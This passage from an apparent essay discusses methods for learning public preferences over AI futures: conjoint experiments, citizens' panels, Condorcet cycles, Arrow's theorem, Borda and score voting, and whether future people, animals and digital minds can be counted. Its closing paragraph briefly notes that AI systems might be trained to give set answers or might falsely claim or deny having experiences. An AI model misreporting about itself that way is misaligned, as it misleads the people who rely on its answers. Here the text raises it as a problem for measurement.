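A conjoint experiment can avoid loaded names and bundled features by asking people to choose between pairs of options whose features vary at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the options are proposals for regulating AI. One might aim to protect people from harm and apply nationally, while the other promotes innovation and applies internationally. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's support without asking people how much weight they give it.

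The same design could work for long-term futures. Half of the scenarios with a benevolent dictator might include voting, and half of the egalitarian utopias might have no robots that can suffer. If people rejected the dictator only when the scenario included the lethal devices, researchers would know that people objected to the devices. However, the method has trouble with combinations that can't exist, and people may have no settled opinion about a choice they have only just seen.

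Deliberative panels give participants time to learn and argue before they answer. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss a Colorado law on automated decisions, and compared them with control groups that didn't deliberate. The lab describes the event in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. A month later, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals on AI in society, published in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither panel compared long-term futures, but either format could be used to do so. Organisers would still have to decide which futures to present and which experts participants hear from.

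### When majorities go round in a circle

Even if pollsters solved all these problems and everyone had a clear and stable ranking, the public as a whole might not have one. Imagine three groups of equal size who rank three of Tegmark's futures.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Benevolent dictator | Gatekeeper | Egalitarian utopia |
| Group 2 | Gatekeeper | Egalitarian utopia | Benevolent dictator |
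| Group 3 | Egalitarian utopia | Benevolent dictator | Gatekeeper |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the dictator to the Gatekeeper. Groups 1 and 2 prefer the Gatekeeper to the utopia. Groups 2 and 3 prefer the utopia to the dictator. So whichever future the public adopts, two-thirds of people would prefer the same alternative.

If people vote on two of the futures first and then put the winner against the third, the future left out of the first vote wins. The utopia wins if the first vote is between the dictator and the Gatekeeper, the dictator wins if it is between the Gatekeeper and the utopia, and the Gatekeeper wins if it is between the dictator and the utopia. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the result without changing anyone's vote.

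Cycles like this become more likely as the number of options grows. If many people ranked the options at random, the chance that no option would beat all the others head-to-head would be about 9% with three options and more than half with twelve. Real opinions aren't random, and the voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey produced no cycle. Standards beat a ban by 66% to 21%, a ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, and standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.

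The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting methods can't fully escape the problem. Suppose that there are at least three options, and that a method has to turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for the group. No method can satisfy all three of these conditions:

1. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
2. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
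3. No single person's ranking always becomes the group's ranking.

The theorem covers methods that must work for every possible set of rankings, so a particular public may still be able to reach a consistent choice. The economist Duncan Black had shown that majority voting works if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Policies on AI may come close to this, with no regulation at one end, a ban at the other and safety standards in between. The three futures can't be arranged this way, because the middle of three options on a line is never anyone's last choice, and each of these futures is last for one of the groups. Futures that differ in safety, welfare and self-government at once are less likely to fit on a line than policies that differ mainly in strictness.

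Another way out is to give up the second condition, as a Borda count does. Each person's last choice gets no points, the second-to-last gets one, and so on. Suppose three people rank the dictator first, the utopia second and 1984 third, and two rank the utopia first, 1984 second and the dictator third. The utopia wins with 7 points to the dictator's 6. If someone deletes 1984, which came last with 2 points, the dictator beats the utopia by three votes to two. Groups can therefore get the same rank reversal as a single analyst who rescales scores.

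People could also score each future by how much they like it. Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings, and scores contain more information. Suppose the three groups give these scores.

| | Benevolent dictator | Gatekeeper | Egalitarian utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Group 3 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 13 |

The Gatekeeper now wins easily, because group 1 likes it almost as much as its own favourite. But the total is meaningful only if a point represents the same strength of preference for everyone, which is harder to establish between people than when one person sets their own weights. A group can also gain by exaggerating. If group 1 claimed to value the Gatekeeper at 0, the Gatekeeper's total would fall to 14 and the dictator would win.

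A group can also settle for a partial ranking. It could rule out any future that everyone likes less than some other future, then either leave the rest unranked, as Sen would recommend, or bargain over them. Three groups that can't agree on one future for everyone might still agree to divide the available resources.

### The people and minds that no poll reaches

Most of these polls covered only Americans, though the rest of the world would also have to live in whichever future came about. Pollsters could fix that with enough money, but they can't interview future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, 1.25 trillion people will live during the next 10,000 years, and those alive today are less than 1% of them.

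People today can try to guess what later generations would want, but who those generations are depends on the choice. The farmers of Reversion and the inhabitants of the benevolent dictator's sectors would be different people, and each group might be glad of the history that produced it. After Self-destruction, there would be nobody to object. Imagining a vote among future people is therefore not enough, because someone must first decide which possible people get to vote.

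Humans have to judge on behalf of animals, and may not use the standards they apply to themselves. In experiments by Schubert and colleagues, participants were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras than when they were humans. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to feel less for the individual zebras. Someone who judges for animals this way might protect every species but pay little attention to how individual animals live.

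Digital minds might one day outnumber both. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, whose median estimate was a 50% chance that computers capable of subjective experience will exist by 2050. Assuming the first such mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040, many respondents expected digital minds to match the total welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Respondents disagreed about whether those lives would be good or bad overall, and expected the public to underestimate how much was at stake for digital minds. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously.

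Unlike an animal or a person who hasn't been born, a digital mind could fill in a questionnaire. But its makers, which the experts expected to be mostly companies, might have trained it to give a particular answer. Some systems might also falsely claim or deny having experiences, so a pollster would have to know which ones to believe before counting their answers.
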